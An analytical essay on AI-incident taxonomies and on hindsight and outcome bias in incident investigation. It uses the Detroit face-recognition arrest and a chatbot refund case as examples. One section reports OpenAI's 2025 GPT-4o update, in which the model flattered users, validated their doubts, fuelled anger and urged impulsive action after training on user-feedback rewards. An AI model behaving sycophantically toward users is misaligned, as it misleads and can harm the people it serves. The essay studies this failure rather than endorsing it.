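The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* lists three taxonomies. CSET, the Georgetown research group, designed one of them to record harm. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*, an incident counts as AI harm only if annotators can link the harm directly to the behaviour of an AI system. Annotators also record the sector, how independently the system operated, and whether people were treated worse because of a characteristic such as race or religion.

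CSET's definition of harm affects how sectors compare in its charts. Its annotators labelled 15 incidents in education and 16 in law enforcement, which makes the two sectors look similar. But only 6 of the education incidents met the definition, compared with 14 of those in law enforcement.

*A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) presents the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy (GMF), which is for finding technical causes. Annotators record what the system was for, how its developers built it, and which technical failures led to the harm. One such failure is "distributional bias", which roughly means that the training data represented some groups or situations badly. News stories nearly always reveal the goal but often omit the rest, so annotators infer the likely methods and failures from earlier incidents involving systems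 with the same goal and from their own expertise.

MIT has two taxonomies. Its causal taxonomy covers who or what mainly caused the problem (a human, an AI or "other"), whether the result was intentional, and whether it happened before or after deployment. Its domain taxonomy has seven domains, such as misinformation, and 24 subdomains. The domain taxonomy mixes harms, such as "environmental harm", with categories that are closer to causes, such as "governance failure" and "lack of capability or robustness", although Sidhu and colleagues describe it as a classification of harms. An incident in which poor governance led to pollution would therefore fit two categories.

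People have applied CSET's taxonomy and GMF to only part of the database. Paeth and colleagues reported in 2024 that, of more than 750 incidents, 214 had CSET labels and 188 had GMF labels. MIT's coverage is much wider because it uses language models to label incidents. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Incident timeline* says the models have classified every incident in the database.

Sidhu and colleagues write that nobody has applied any taxonomy to the full AI Incident Database, though they may mean the labels that the database itself displays. Its *MIT* page has labels for 988 incidents, compared with 1,600 in MIT's own tracker. Either way, a researcher who wants labels for every incident has to use machine-generated ones, which MIT says agree with an expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other.

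### One arrest, four sets of labels

In January 2020, police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches from a shop. NPR's *'The Computer Got It Wrong'* (2020) describes how detectives zoomed in on grainy security footage and ran the suspect's face through face-recognition software, which matched it to Williams. He had nothing to do with the theft but spent 30 hours in jail.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 74* has labels from several taxonomies, including an early version of CSET's. For each label, the last column of the table gives a guess at what someone might recommend after seeing only that label.

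| Taxonomy | Label for the arrest | Possible recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| CSET, early version | Failures of "specification" and "assurance"; high autonomy | Monitor the software and put a person in charge of it |
| GMF | Goal: face recognition | Look for technical faults common in face recognition, such as unbalanced training images |
| MIT causal | AI, unintentional, post-deployment | Correct the software now in use |
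| MIT domain | Unequal performance across groups | Measure the software's accuracy for each racial group |

The "high autonomy" label looks like a mistake. CSET defined a high-autonomy system as one that acts without human involvement, and a low-autonomy system as one that gives a human information to help with a decision. In Detroit, detectives chose the image and ran the search, and officers made the arrest. The same database entry lists the software as a decision support system. Someone who trusted the label might recommend adding a human to the process, although several people were already involved.

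MIT's "AI" label also leaves out the detectives' role. An annotator could have defended "human" just as well, because MIT's definitions count "improper use of AI systems" as a human cause. Under CSET's current definition, an annotator would have to decide whether the jail time was *directly* linked to the software's behaviour, given how much police work came between the match and the jailing. Most would probably decide that it was, though the detectives' choices are one reason for doubt.

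Detroit mostly changed how its police used the software. The OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* (2026), a machine-written summary covering three mistaken identifications, reports that policy changes and a 2024 legal settlement brought stricter rules, and that searches have fallen by 91% since 2023. None of the MIT or GMF labels in the table indicates that kind of remedy.

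Better software might also have helped. According to the headline of one news story in the database's entry, the Detroit police chief said the software misidentified people 96% of the time. If that was even roughly right, halving the errors would still have left about half the matches wrong, and the police would still have needed rules about what to do with a match.

### One label where several apply

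MIT gives each of 988 incidents a single label for who caused it: AI for 699, human for 281 and "other" for 8. When an arrest involved both a bad match by the AI and hasty detectives, the labeller has to leave something out.

Suppose a researcher collects 100 incidents. Of these, 60 involved both a technical fault in the AI system and weak human oversight, 10 involved only a technical fault, and 30 involved only weak oversight. Under the researcher's taxonomy, each incident gets one label, and the researcher must look for technical faults first.

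| Rule for labelling | Technical fault | Weak oversight |
|---|---|---|
| One label, faults first | 70 | 30 |
| One label, oversight first | 10 | 90 |
| All labels that apply | 70 | 90 |

If a labeller gives each incident one label and checks for technical faults first, technical faults seem more than twice as common as weak oversight, and a company with money for one programme would probably spend it on engineering. If the labeller applies every label that fits, weak oversight is the more common problem. Both methods label the same incidents accurately, so the ranking depends entirely on how the labeller treats the 60 incidents that involved both problems.

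Labellers tend to put faults first even without a written instruction to do so. They may not notice they are following this rule when a news story opens with "the chatbot invented a refund policy" and the missing supervision appears only in the twelfth paragraph or not at all.

The growing number of deepfake scams makes this a practical problem. MIT reports that the share of incidents with a human cause rose every year from 2021 to 2025, as did the share that were intentional. A criminal who fakes a video of a company's boss is a cause of the scam, but the developer of the video generator may also have left out safeguards, and the bank may have approved a large transfer after one video call. If "human" refers to the criminal, the trend supports spending more on catching criminals but gives no reason to examine the generator or the bank.

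When each incident is assigned to only one category, a rise in one category's share lowers the combined share of the others. MIT finds that the proportion of incidents due to a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025, while the proportion involving fraud rose. This doesn't show that AI systems became more reliable, because a category's share can fall while its number of incidents grows. For example, if reliability failures went from 50 incidents out of 100 to 60 out of 200, their share would fall from 50% to 30%.

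GMF avoids the problem by letting annotators use as many labels as they like. Pittaras and McGregor recorded an average of 3.78 technical failures per incident in the first 41 incidents they labelled. But a company can't tell from a list of nearly four failures which to fix first, and an annotator who adds labels freely will make every problem look common. Charts of multiple labels are also easy to misread. In the example above, weak oversight appears in 90% of the incidents but makes up only 56% of the labels (90 out of 160).

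### Causes that have no category

An annotator can't record a cause that the taxonomy leaves out. GMF covers technical failures, but when somebody uses a deepfake to spread lies about an election, the software has usually worked as its developers intended. Paeth and colleagues acknowledge this and say annotators needn't apply GMF to such incidents.

That rule is reasonable for annotators, but it affects what readers can conclude from the results. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Incident overview*, about half of all reported incidents were intentional, and the systems involved were most often tools for making deepfake videos. A chart of GMF's technical failures would therefore leave out much of what people now report. Someone who took it for a chart of all AI incidents would overestimate how much harm engineers could prevent by fixing faults.

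*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* classifies 499 reported incidents with a taxonomy that includes problems with how people use AI. It finds that most had use-related causes and recommends prioritizing non-technical remedies. Nobody could have reached that conclusion by counting GMF's technical failures. The comparison isn't a clean test of the two taxonomies, because GMF's annotators labelled many incidents involving self-driving cars and face recognition, while these 499 all involved generative AI. Misuse may actually be a bigger part of the problem with video generators than with self-driving cars.

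A category can also be too broad to be useful. Agarwal and Nene propose four causes of AI failure in telecoms, energy and similar infrastructure. Three are misconfiguration, missed maintenance and security weaknesses. The fourth, "human-related AI errors", covers both design flaws and mistakes in oversight. A phone company could find that 40% of its failures belonged in the fourth category and still not know whether to hire designers or supervisors.

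### Unknown causes filed as known ones

Reporters often don't know why an AI system failed, and Paeth and colleagues point out that even the company may have lost the evidence, so many incidents probably have no clear cause. Yet in MIT's labels, the responsible entity is "other", the category for ambiguous cases, in only 8 of 988 incidents, and the intent is "other" in only 12.

Press reports seem unlikely to have settled who was mainly responsible in 99% of cases. GMF's annotators, who were engineers and researchers with PhD-level expertise, were much less certain. In the first 41 incidents, they treated just over half of their labels as merely likely. The comparison is a little unfair, since it is easier to tell from press reports whether somebody meant to cause harm than why a neural network failed. Even so, some of MIT's 988 confident answers are probably guesses.

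Guesses distort the counts most when they all favor the same category. Suppose that, of 100 reports, 25 contain clear evidence that the AI system was responsible, 25 contain clear evidence that a person was, and 50 leave it unclear. If the labeller defaults to "AI" in the unclear cases, the chart will show 75 incidents caused by AI and 25 caused by people. The counts alone can't show whether MIT's language models have a default like this, but a researcher could test for one by removing the evidence about responsibility from reports and checking whether the models still choose "AI".

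MIT's timing labels have a related weakness. They record when the problem occurred, and products rarely hurt the public before they are in use. The counts, 958 incidents after deployment and only 22 before it, could therefore mislead readers into thinking that testing before launch isn't very important. In the refund case, the shop skipped a test before launch and the chatbot made its promise afterwards. MIT's taxonomy would almost certainly label the case "post-deployment", although the auditor's whole complaint was about what happened before launch.

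### Categories that go out of date

Sidhu and colleagues point out that a taxonomy of AI methods from before the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots, would now put most incidents under "other". GMF's designers planned for this by letting annotators add new labels as they go, but someone still has to apply them. On the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page, the four technologies that annotators most often identified with near certainty are all common in systems that analyse images. The most common goal is autonomous driving, with 37 incidents, compared with 18 for chatbots. An engineer who consulted the page in late 2026 would learn more about the concerns of around 2020 than about current ones.

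Updating the categories can also mean that old and new figures may not be comparable. An earlier Japanese version of the AI Incident Database's MIT page had 270 incidents under system failures and 157 under malicious use. The later English version has 261 and 283. Malicious use has overtaken system failures, which fits the rise in deepfake scams. But new incidents can't explain the drop in system failures, so someone must have relabelled at least nine of those incidents or removed them from the database.

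These nine incidents show that labels can change between versions, but they don't explain the reversal. A researcher would have to compare incidents one by one to find out how much the labels have changed. The share of incidents that would count as high-risk under the EU AI Act has also changed, from 35% in an older version of the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* to 26% now. Recent incidents may involve less risky systems, or the language models may now apply the Act's categories differently.

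### People underrate what a list leaves out

The experiments with shortened lists of causes, mentioned earlier, suggest that people are bad at correcting for a missing category, though a careful reader could in principle do so. In *Fault trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) gave people a diagram of reasons a car might not start and asked them to estimate how often each was the cause. The full version had six branches, including the battery, the fuel system and the ignition, plus a seventh for "all other problems". People who saw this version put 7.8% of failures in the seventh branch.

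A second group saw a version without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and mischief such as vandalism. The first group had given those three a total of 39%, so "all other problems" should have risen to about 47%, but it rose only to 14%. A third group saw a version without the battery, the fuel system and other engine problems. They gave "all other problems" 23%, when it should have been about 61%. People had mostly overlooked the missing causes and assigned the difference to the branches still listed.

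The researchers also found that people considered a problem more important when the diagram showed it as two branches instead of one. Adding more detail to the diagram had only small effects.

Psychologists have disagreed about why this happens. The original explanation was that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, and a list brings its own contents to mind. Hirt and Castellan argued in 1988 that vague category boundaries partly explain the effect, because people remember the missing cause but file it under another category. For example, someone who can't find a branch for ignition problems may count a loose cable as a battery problem and raise the estimate for the battery.

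Russo and Kolzow, in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994), tested these explanations by having people think of causes and sort them into categories as separate tasks. They also varied how believable the story behind the diagram was, in case people assumed the experimenters had listed everything important. They concluded that such estimates were broadly vulnerable to how easily people could think of examples, and that vague categories could make the problem worse.

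Fox and Clemen offer a simpler explanation in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005). They suggest that people start by giving every listed category an equal share of the probability, then adjust for what they know, but not by enough. An equal share is 14% with seven branches and 25% with the four in both shortened versions. This would explain why people gave "all other problems" a higher probability when there were fewer branches, though still one that was far too low.

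If Fox and Clemen are right, the designer of a taxonomy can influence people's estimates by deciding how finely to divide it. "Governance failure" is one of MIT's 24 subdomains, so a manager estimating how often each one occurs would start with an estimate of about 4% for it. If MIT replaced it with separate subdomains for launch approval, supervision, staffing and handling complaints, the manager would start with a combined estimate of about 15% (4 out of 27) for the same incidents.

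In these experiments, people estimated frequencies from memory. An annotator works from a written report, and might notice a rushed launch if the report describes it vividly, even without a category for it. The effect is probably stronger when a company uses a taxonomy as a checklist before it has any evidence, because the list then influences which evidence people collect.

### Open questions and tick boxes

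Reporting forms raise the same issue earlier, when the company involved first describes the incident. Sidhu and colleagues compare two approaches. The European Commission's template has open questions ("What went wrong with the system?" and "What is the likely cause?") and leaves the definitive root cause to a later report. The OECD's *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* (2025) instead has the reporter choose from set options. The reporter states whether the AI system was a direct cause or a contributing factor, can select causes such as overreliance, intentional misuse and human error, and can then describe failures in the data, the model or the wider system.

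Even the open questions steer answers through their wording. If the online shop had to fill in the Commission's template for the refund case, an employee asked what went wrong "with the system" would naturally write about the chatbot, and an employee asked for "the likely cause" would probably give only one. "The chatbot made up a refund rule because of a language model error" would be a complete answer to both questions, but the regulator would learn nothing from it about the skipped test.

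The OECD's options would at least make the employee consider whether people had relied on the chatbot too much. They could also produce a misleading answer. The employee might tick "human error" because nobody in customer support spotted the promise, even though the shop had never asked anyone to look.

There is a good argument for the Commission's approach in the first few days, when a company may have little idea what happened. A box ticked early can become the official explanation, whereas a vague sentence leaves room for a follow-up question. But Sidhu and colleagues warn that open questions without enough guidance may produce uninformative reports unless a formal investigation follows, and a regulator with hundreds of reports won't investigate them all.

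The two forms also differ in whose harm they cover. Sidhu and colleagues say the Commission focuses narrowly on users, while the OECD includes groups such as children, businesses and trade unions. In Detroit, the police department was the user of the face-recognition software, not Robert Williams. Many of the people harmed in the 499 generative AI incidents weren't users either.

### Why people still need categories

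Sorting incidents into categories causes all of these problems, but a collection of incidents would lose most of its value without it. An engineer about to launch a face-recognition system doesn't have time to read more than 6,000 news reports. With GMF, the engineer can find two dozen incidents involving systems with the same goal in a few seconds and read those reports properly. The labels only need to be roughly right for this kind of search, because the engineer will see the details in the reports. The distortions matter much more to someone who counts the labels without reading the reports.

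Some useful lessons also require looking across many incidents. CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* points out that many harmful incidents involved systems built for a single purpose, while many AI policies single out models with broad capabilities, often using computing power as the measure. Such policies do little about a badly designed system that needs hardly any computing power. This argument would hold even if the database missed half of all incidents, as long as the single-purpose cases were real and serious.

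The AI Incident Database has never claimed that one taxonomy could be enough. *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents*, which it published when it launched its first taxonomy in 2021, said that reasonable people would have good reasons to classify the same incident differently. Sidhu and colleagues agree, and contrast taxonomies with legal definitions. Two conflicting definitions can leave a company unsure whether it has to report an incident, but a researcher can use a taxonomy of harms and a taxonomy of causes side by side. In the Detroit case, using both would still have left out the detectives' role. The combination would work better if one taxonomy covered how organisations use AI.

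GMF also partly addresses the problem of guesswork. Annotators mark each label "known" if they are nearly certain of it and "potential" if they think it is probable. They attach the passage from the news report that supports the label, and can add a comment explaining their reasoning. Readers can check the labels, and later annotators can upgrade or downgrade them when new evidence appears.

The "known" and "potential" marks help only if researchers use them when counting incidents. GMF's annotators marked "transformer" as a potential technology in 33 incidents. It isn't among the five most common known technologies, so they were nearly certain of it in at most 26. A researcher who counted only the known labels to be careful would miss most of the incidents that probably involved the technology behind modern chatbots. Counting both kinds of label and reporting them separately would avoid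 this.

Annotators look up earlier incidents when they assign potential labels, so early judgements can influence later ones. If the first few annotators attribute face-recognition failures to distributional bias, later annotators will find those labels when they search for similar cases, and may choose the same label because it seems to be the usual cause. After 20 incidents, the labels could show a strong pattern based on very few independent judgements. A researcher can test for this by asking new annotators to label the same reports without seeing anyone else's labels.

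## Hindsight bias and outcome bias in judging decisions

Annotators and investigators nearly always start work after the harm has happened, so they know the outcome, which the people they are judging didn't. Psychologists have found that this knowledge distorts judgments in two ways. Hindsight bias is the tendency to think an outcome was more foreseeable than it was. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the decision-maker knew at the time.

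Suppose the manager who launched the shop's chatbot had reasonably estimated, given what anyone at the shop knew, a 5% chance of a costly false promise. After the refund dispute, one reviewer shows hindsight bias by saying the chance was obviously more like 50%. Another reviewer accepts the 5% but shows outcome bias by calling the launch reckless, although she would have called the same launch sensible if no customer had complained. Finding the manager's original risk assessment might change the first reviewer's mind but not the second's, because she already accepts the figure.

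### Fischhoff's experiments

In his classic experiments on hindsight bias, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave Israeli university students a short passage about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814 (Fischhoff, 2003, *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of the 1975 paper). The passage contained reasons to expect either side to win. There were only about 12,000 Gurkhas, but they were brave and knew how to fight in the mountains, and the British officers learned caution only after some sharp defeats.

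One group of students read the passage and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Four other groups read the same passage with an extra final sentence stating one of the outcomes as fact. The sentence was false for three of these groups.

| Outcome | Average estimate by students who didn't know the outcome | Average estimate by students who read that this outcome happened |
|---|---|---|
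| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff found the same pattern with passages about a near-riot in Atlanta and two patients in therapy. In all 24 comparisons, students gave an outcome a higher probability if they believed it had happened. The average difference was 10.8 percentage points.

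The outcome students read also changed which facts seemed important to them. On a seven-point scale, those who read that the British had won rated the relevance of the officers' hard-earned caution at an average of 5.78, compared with 4.11 for those who read that the Gurkhas had won.

These students might have been reasoning well, since someone who learns that the Gurkhas won could sensibly conclude that mountain fighting mattered more than the passage suggested. It is harder to defend the answers in Fischhoff's next experiment this way, because he told 80 students an outcome and asked them to answer as they would have if they hadn't known it. Their estimates for that outcome were still 9.2 points too high on average, so the instruction to ignore it made little difference. Another 94 students guessed the answers of people who didn't know what had happened, which is close to what an accident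 investigator does. Knowing the outcome raised their guesses by 8.7 points.

The results varied between passages. When students tried to ignore the outcome of the Gurkha war, the average shift was only about one point, which Fischhoff attributes to sampling error.

Later attempts to repeat the work have also had mixed results. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated the experiment on ignoring the outcome with 890 people and found a clear effect, averaging 0.60 standard deviations according to FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications. The catalogue also lists two failures. In one, Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, tested 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference in their main comparisons, and an effect of only 0.12 when they combined them all. The other may not be independent,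 because its summary reports the same result in almost the same words and it also studied depressive symptoms. Hindsight bias is probably real, but an investigator shouldn't assume that it is equally strong everywhere, or that 10 points is the right correction.

### Judging a decision by its result

To test for outcome bias, researchers need to keep the risk fixed, so that people can't rate a decision lower because a bad outcome makes it seem riskier. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) did this by stating the odds. In one scenario, a 55-year-old man has chest pain that stops him from working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. His doctor decides to operate.

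Twenty students rated the decision on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). They gave it an average of 0.85 if the operation succeeded and −0.05 if the man died. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether the outcome should count, and seven said it shouldn't. Those seven still gave better ratings to decisions that had turned out well.

The original study had a tiny sample, and each student rated both versions, so some remembered and repeated their earlier answer. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, fixed both problems by showing 692 people only one version each. The gap in ratings grew, with the doctor's decision scoring 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death.

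But most of these people thought the outcome *should* count. Only 44 said that it probably or definitely shouldn't, and they too rated successful decisions higher. It is less clear that the others were biased, because they were applying a standard they believed in. Baron and Hershey would reply that the standard is mistaken here. The doctor knew the 8% figure when deciding but could not have known that the patient would die, so the death doesn't help the next doctor who faces the same choice with the same odds.

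Baron and Hershey thought hindsight bias might also affect judgments of decisions, by making a bad result seem more likely than it was. Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch, in *Looking back on the London Olympics*, report that outcome bias and hindsight bias are independent. If so, an investigation team that corrects its risk estimates for hindsight bias may still judge whoever took the risk too harshly.

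### Do experts do better?

Students judging imaginary patients might be easier to sway than professionals judging their own field. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 practising anaesthetists to judge whether care had been appropriate in 21 cases in which a patient had been injured. They wrote a second version of each case that differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent, and each anaesthetist saw only one version.

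The severity of the injury significantly affected ratings in 15 of the 21 cases, although the care was identical. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one reduced the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the opposite change raised it by 28 points.

Outcome bias can also make reviewers look more reliable than they are. *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies* (Cooper, 1992) reports a talk by Cheney about a study in which pairs of reviewers read the same insurance claims. The reviewers agreed only slightly about the quality of care when the injury was temporary and agreed better when it was permanent, but Cooper notes that this could be because reviewers tend to condemn the care when the injury is permanent. Two people reviewing an AI company's worst incidents might agree for the same reason.

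There is less evidence about people with experience of investigations. *Investigators are human too*, a study of judgments about patient safety incidents, found that people held staff more responsible when the outcome was worse, but rated incidents of every severity about equally avoidable, at around 4 out of 5. The researchers suggest that these high ratings may reflect hindsight bias. The incidents may also simply have been avoidable, and it is hard to tell without ratings from people who didn't know the outcome.

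*Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias* found hindsight bias and outcome bias among doctors in acute care. It couldn't test whether serving on a disciplinary committee reduces these biases, because only one participant had done so.

### What made sense at the time

Many safety researchers try to avoid both biases by assuming that people generally do what makes sense to them at the time, a principle David Woods and Richard Cook call local rationality. An investigator who uses it reconstructs what the people involved knew, were trying to achieve and were paying attention to. Dekker writes in *Reconstructing human contribution to accidents* that investigators almost always know more about an accident than the people involved did. That extra knowledge can easily make a difficult decision look careless.

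In the refund case, an investigator might find that the manager knew the chatbot had answered 500 delivery questions correctly, wanted to shorten the Christmas queues, and was worried mainly about rude replies. These findings would make launching without a refund test look like an understandable mistake. The investigator could then ask why the shop's launch process let a manager choose what to test based on their main worry.

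An investigator using local rationality can explain why a manager didn't think about refunds without concluding that the manager had no reason to. If the refunds team had asked for a test and the manager had deleted the email, the reconstruction would include the email as evidence that the manager had a reason. A critic could object that local rationality excuses everyone, since almost any decision makes sense to the person making it. That would be true if the investigator stopped at explaining why the decision made sense.

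### OpenAI's two explanations

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April, began to withdraw the update three days later, and then explained the failure twice in four days.

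The first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), appeared on 29 April. In it, OpenAI blamed training that focused too much on short-term user feedback, such as thumbs-up clicks, and didn't fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. OpenAI promised to refine its training techniques and the model's standing instructions, and to add guardrails for honesty. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison recalls criticising this explanation as "relatively thin".

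OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) gives a more detailed account of the training. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on its own, including a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Together they probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The second explanation also covers the decision to launch. OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers, who chat with each model before its release, had said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. It weighed the testers' unease against the good results and released the update, a decision it now calls "the wrong call".

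The lessons changed along with the causes OpenAI identified. Someone who read only the first explanation would probably look for a better way to train on user feedback. In the second, OpenAI also recommended giving more weight to testers' impressions, adding sycophancy tests and letting problems with a model's behaviour block a launch, even when the numbers look good. OpenAI began with an analysis like the engineer's in the refund case, then added one like the auditor's.

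OpenAI had three more days to investigate before it published the second explanation, and critics had complained about the first, so it would be a mistake to credit the difference to a change of framework. Willison compares the second explanation to a good postmortem of a service outage. It is unusually frank about a decision the company could have left out, but it is still OpenAI's own account of what its staff knew.

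### A clear warning or one of many?

OpenAI writes that, looking back, the testers' impressions "were hinting at something important". Similarly, Fischhoff's students found the British officers' caution more relevant once the students believed the British had won. Fischhoff also quotes Roberta Wohlstetter, who studied the missed warnings before the attack on Pearl Harbor: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear."

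The testers' warning was not very clear at the time. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Staff expected a fairly subtle update and had not yet made people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice a primary focus of their safety work. These circumstances make the decision to launch easier to understand than the phrase "wrong call" suggests.

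OpenAI's earlier decision not to add a sycophancy test is harder to defend, because the case for one doesn't depend on knowing what happened in April. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and the company's published principles for its models discouraged sycophancy. Its researchers were already studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work hadn't become part of the launch process. OpenAI could have added the test before anyone felt uneasy about this update.

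Whether the testers' unease should have stopped the launch depends on how often they feel uneasy about updates that turn out fine. Suppose a company prepares 100 updates, of which 10 would harm users, and its testers feel uneasy about 8 of the harmful updates and 36 of the harmless ones. Their unease is right 8 times out of 44, or 18% of the time, and always acting on it would block 36 harmless updates. If they instead felt uneasy about the same 8 harmful updates and only 4 harmless ones, they would be right two-thirds of the time, and ignoring them would be much harder to justify.

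Even an 18% chance of encouraging many ChatGPT users to act on impulse might be enough reason to wait. OpenAI put ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week, and another week of testing could be a small delay compared with that risk. OpenAI could have weighed these stakes and odds on 23 April.

OpenAI could use its records of earlier launches to judge how strong the April warning was. It had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each one, the records would need to show how many testers objected, how strongly and in what words, what the automated tests found, and what users reported afterwards. The warning was weak if testers had also called several successful updates "slightly off", and looks stronger if they had said it only in April, though five launches are too few to prove much. The records should also include updates that OpenAI held back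 because testers objected, although nobody can be certain how those would have turned out.

The testers' notes would have to date from before each launch. In another study that Fischhoff describes, people predicted the results of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. Weeks or months later, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to the events they believed had happened. A tester interviewed in May 2025 might sincerely remember being much more worried than they had been.

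*Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* found that people's memories of their expectations shifted similarly, even though they rated the outcomes as less foreseeable after learning them. An interviewee who says "nobody could have seen it coming" may therefore also misremember what they expected.

### How much should one failure change a reviewer's mind?

Some of what looks like hindsight bias is arguably just learning. Bad decisions lead to bad outcomes more often than good decisions do, so a bad outcome is evidence about the decision. Baron and Hershey accept this when the reviewer doesn't know everything the decision-maker knew. Fischhoff accepts it too. A judge who had seen the Gurkhas win two of four identical wars, and then learned that they had won a fifth, would be right to raise the estimate of their chance of winning above 50%.

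*Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* describes experiments in which people who learned some facts about a subject showed hindsight bias but also made better estimates about things they hadn't seen before. The bias may be partly a side effect of useful learning.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how far one failure should change a reviewer's judgment. Suppose a reviewer knows little about an AI company and thinks there is a 20% chance that its launch process is careless. Launches cause serious harm 20% of the time under a careless process and 2% of the time under a careful one. Then one of the company's launches causes serious harm.

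P(careless, given harm) = (0.20 × 0.20) / (0.20 × 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.02) = 0.040 / 0.056 ≈ 71%

A single failure should change the reviewer's view of the process from probably careful to probably careless. A defender of the company would be wrong to dismiss this change as hindsight bias.

The estimated risk of harm should rise by much less. Before the failure, the reviewer would have put the risk of a launch at 5.6% (the 0.056 in the calculation). Afterwards, the estimate for a similar launch is about 15% (0.71 × 20% + 0.29 × 2%). That is nearly three times as high, but about 85% of such launches would still go well, so a reviewer who says the harm was bound to happen has gone far beyond the evidence.

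The result depends heavily on the harm rates, and also on what the reviewer already knew. If careless processes caused harm in only 4% of launches, the same failure would raise the chance that this process was careless from 20% to just 33%. With the original harm rates, someone who had already inspected the process and thought there was only a 2% chance that it was careless should raise that to about 17%. An outsider can therefore reasonably change their mind about OpenAI more than an employee who has watched dozens of launches.

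This argument can't explain all the experimental results. Baron and Hershey told people that 8% of patients die from the operation, so one more death gave them no reason to think it was riskier. Fischhoff's students had to say what they would have thought without knowing the outcome, so under Bayes' rule, learning the outcome gave them no reason to change their answer.

The anaesthetists are a harder case because medical records leave things out, and a permanent injury could be a sign of a mistake that nobody wrote down. That could justify part of the 31-point drop. But a reviewer who reasons this way should say that the injury makes an unrecorded mistake more likely, instead of rating the recorded care as worse.

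An AI incident may be a good reason to inspect a company's launch process without being a good reason to punish the person who approved the launch. Whether that person acted badly depends on what they could have known beforehand, and the outcome is only indirect evidence of that.

### Forms that encourage hindsight

Suppose an AI company's incident form has a box marked "warning signs missed". The label implies that there were warning signs and somebody missed them. An employee filling it in after the sycophancy incident would write down the testers' unease, but would have nowhere to record the good test results or earlier warnings that came to nothing. After 50 incidents, the company would have 50 lists of missed warnings and might conclude that its staff always ignore them.

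Methods that work backwards from the harm probably make hindsight bias worse. Fischhoff suggests that people who reason back from an outcome may overlook the other ways things could have gone, just as someone who solves a maze from the exit may not notice where they could have got lost. An investigator who traces the sycophantic model back to the launch, and the launch back to the uneasy testers, does not come across any of the reasons for confidence. Even if that chain of events is accurate, it will make the decision to launch look easier than it was.

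A better form could include questions about what information the team had on launch day, including anything reassuring, and how often similar warnings had come before launches that went well. It could also require a document from before the incident to support any claim that the harm was foreseeable. Some claims would meet this requirement. For example, the Tempe crash was at least partly predictable because Uber's own checks had already caught operators using their phones.

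These questions would probably work better than a warning about hindsight at the top of the form, since Fischhoff's students couldn't ignore the outcome even when he asked them to. But a company could misuse the questions by listing every reassuring test result and leaving out the tests it chose not to run, so the form would need to ask about those too.

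## Counterfactual reasoning and the choice of a cause

A reviewer who manages to set the outcome aside still has to say what caused the harm. This usually involves a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. "A refund test would have prevented the false promise" is a counterfactual because the shop never ran the test.

### The but-for test

Courts in Britain, the United States and the Commonwealth have a standard test for whether an action caused a harm. They ask whether the harm would have happened "but for" the action, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* explains. If it wouldn't have, the action was a cause. According to Ladkin's *Root Cause Analysis* (2012), many accident investigators use the same test without saying so.

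Far too many things pass this test. In the refund case, the chatbot's made-up rule passes, and so does the missing human review, if a reviewer would have stopped the promise. The shop's refund policy passes too, because if the shop had refunded opened headphones, the promise would have been true. Even the moment when the customer pressed "send" may pass, because language models usually generate words partly at random, so she might have got the right answer a minute later. The encyclopedia's example is the defeat of the Spanish Armada, which probably depended on timber in Scotland and oxygen over England. If absences count as causes, it also depended on the absence of Martian spaceships to help the Spanish.

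The test also misses some obvious causes. Suppose two fires merge and burn down a house, and either fire alone would have destroyed it. Neither counts as a cause under the test, because the other would have destroyed the house anyway. Courts find that conclusion absurd and hold whoever started either fire responsible.

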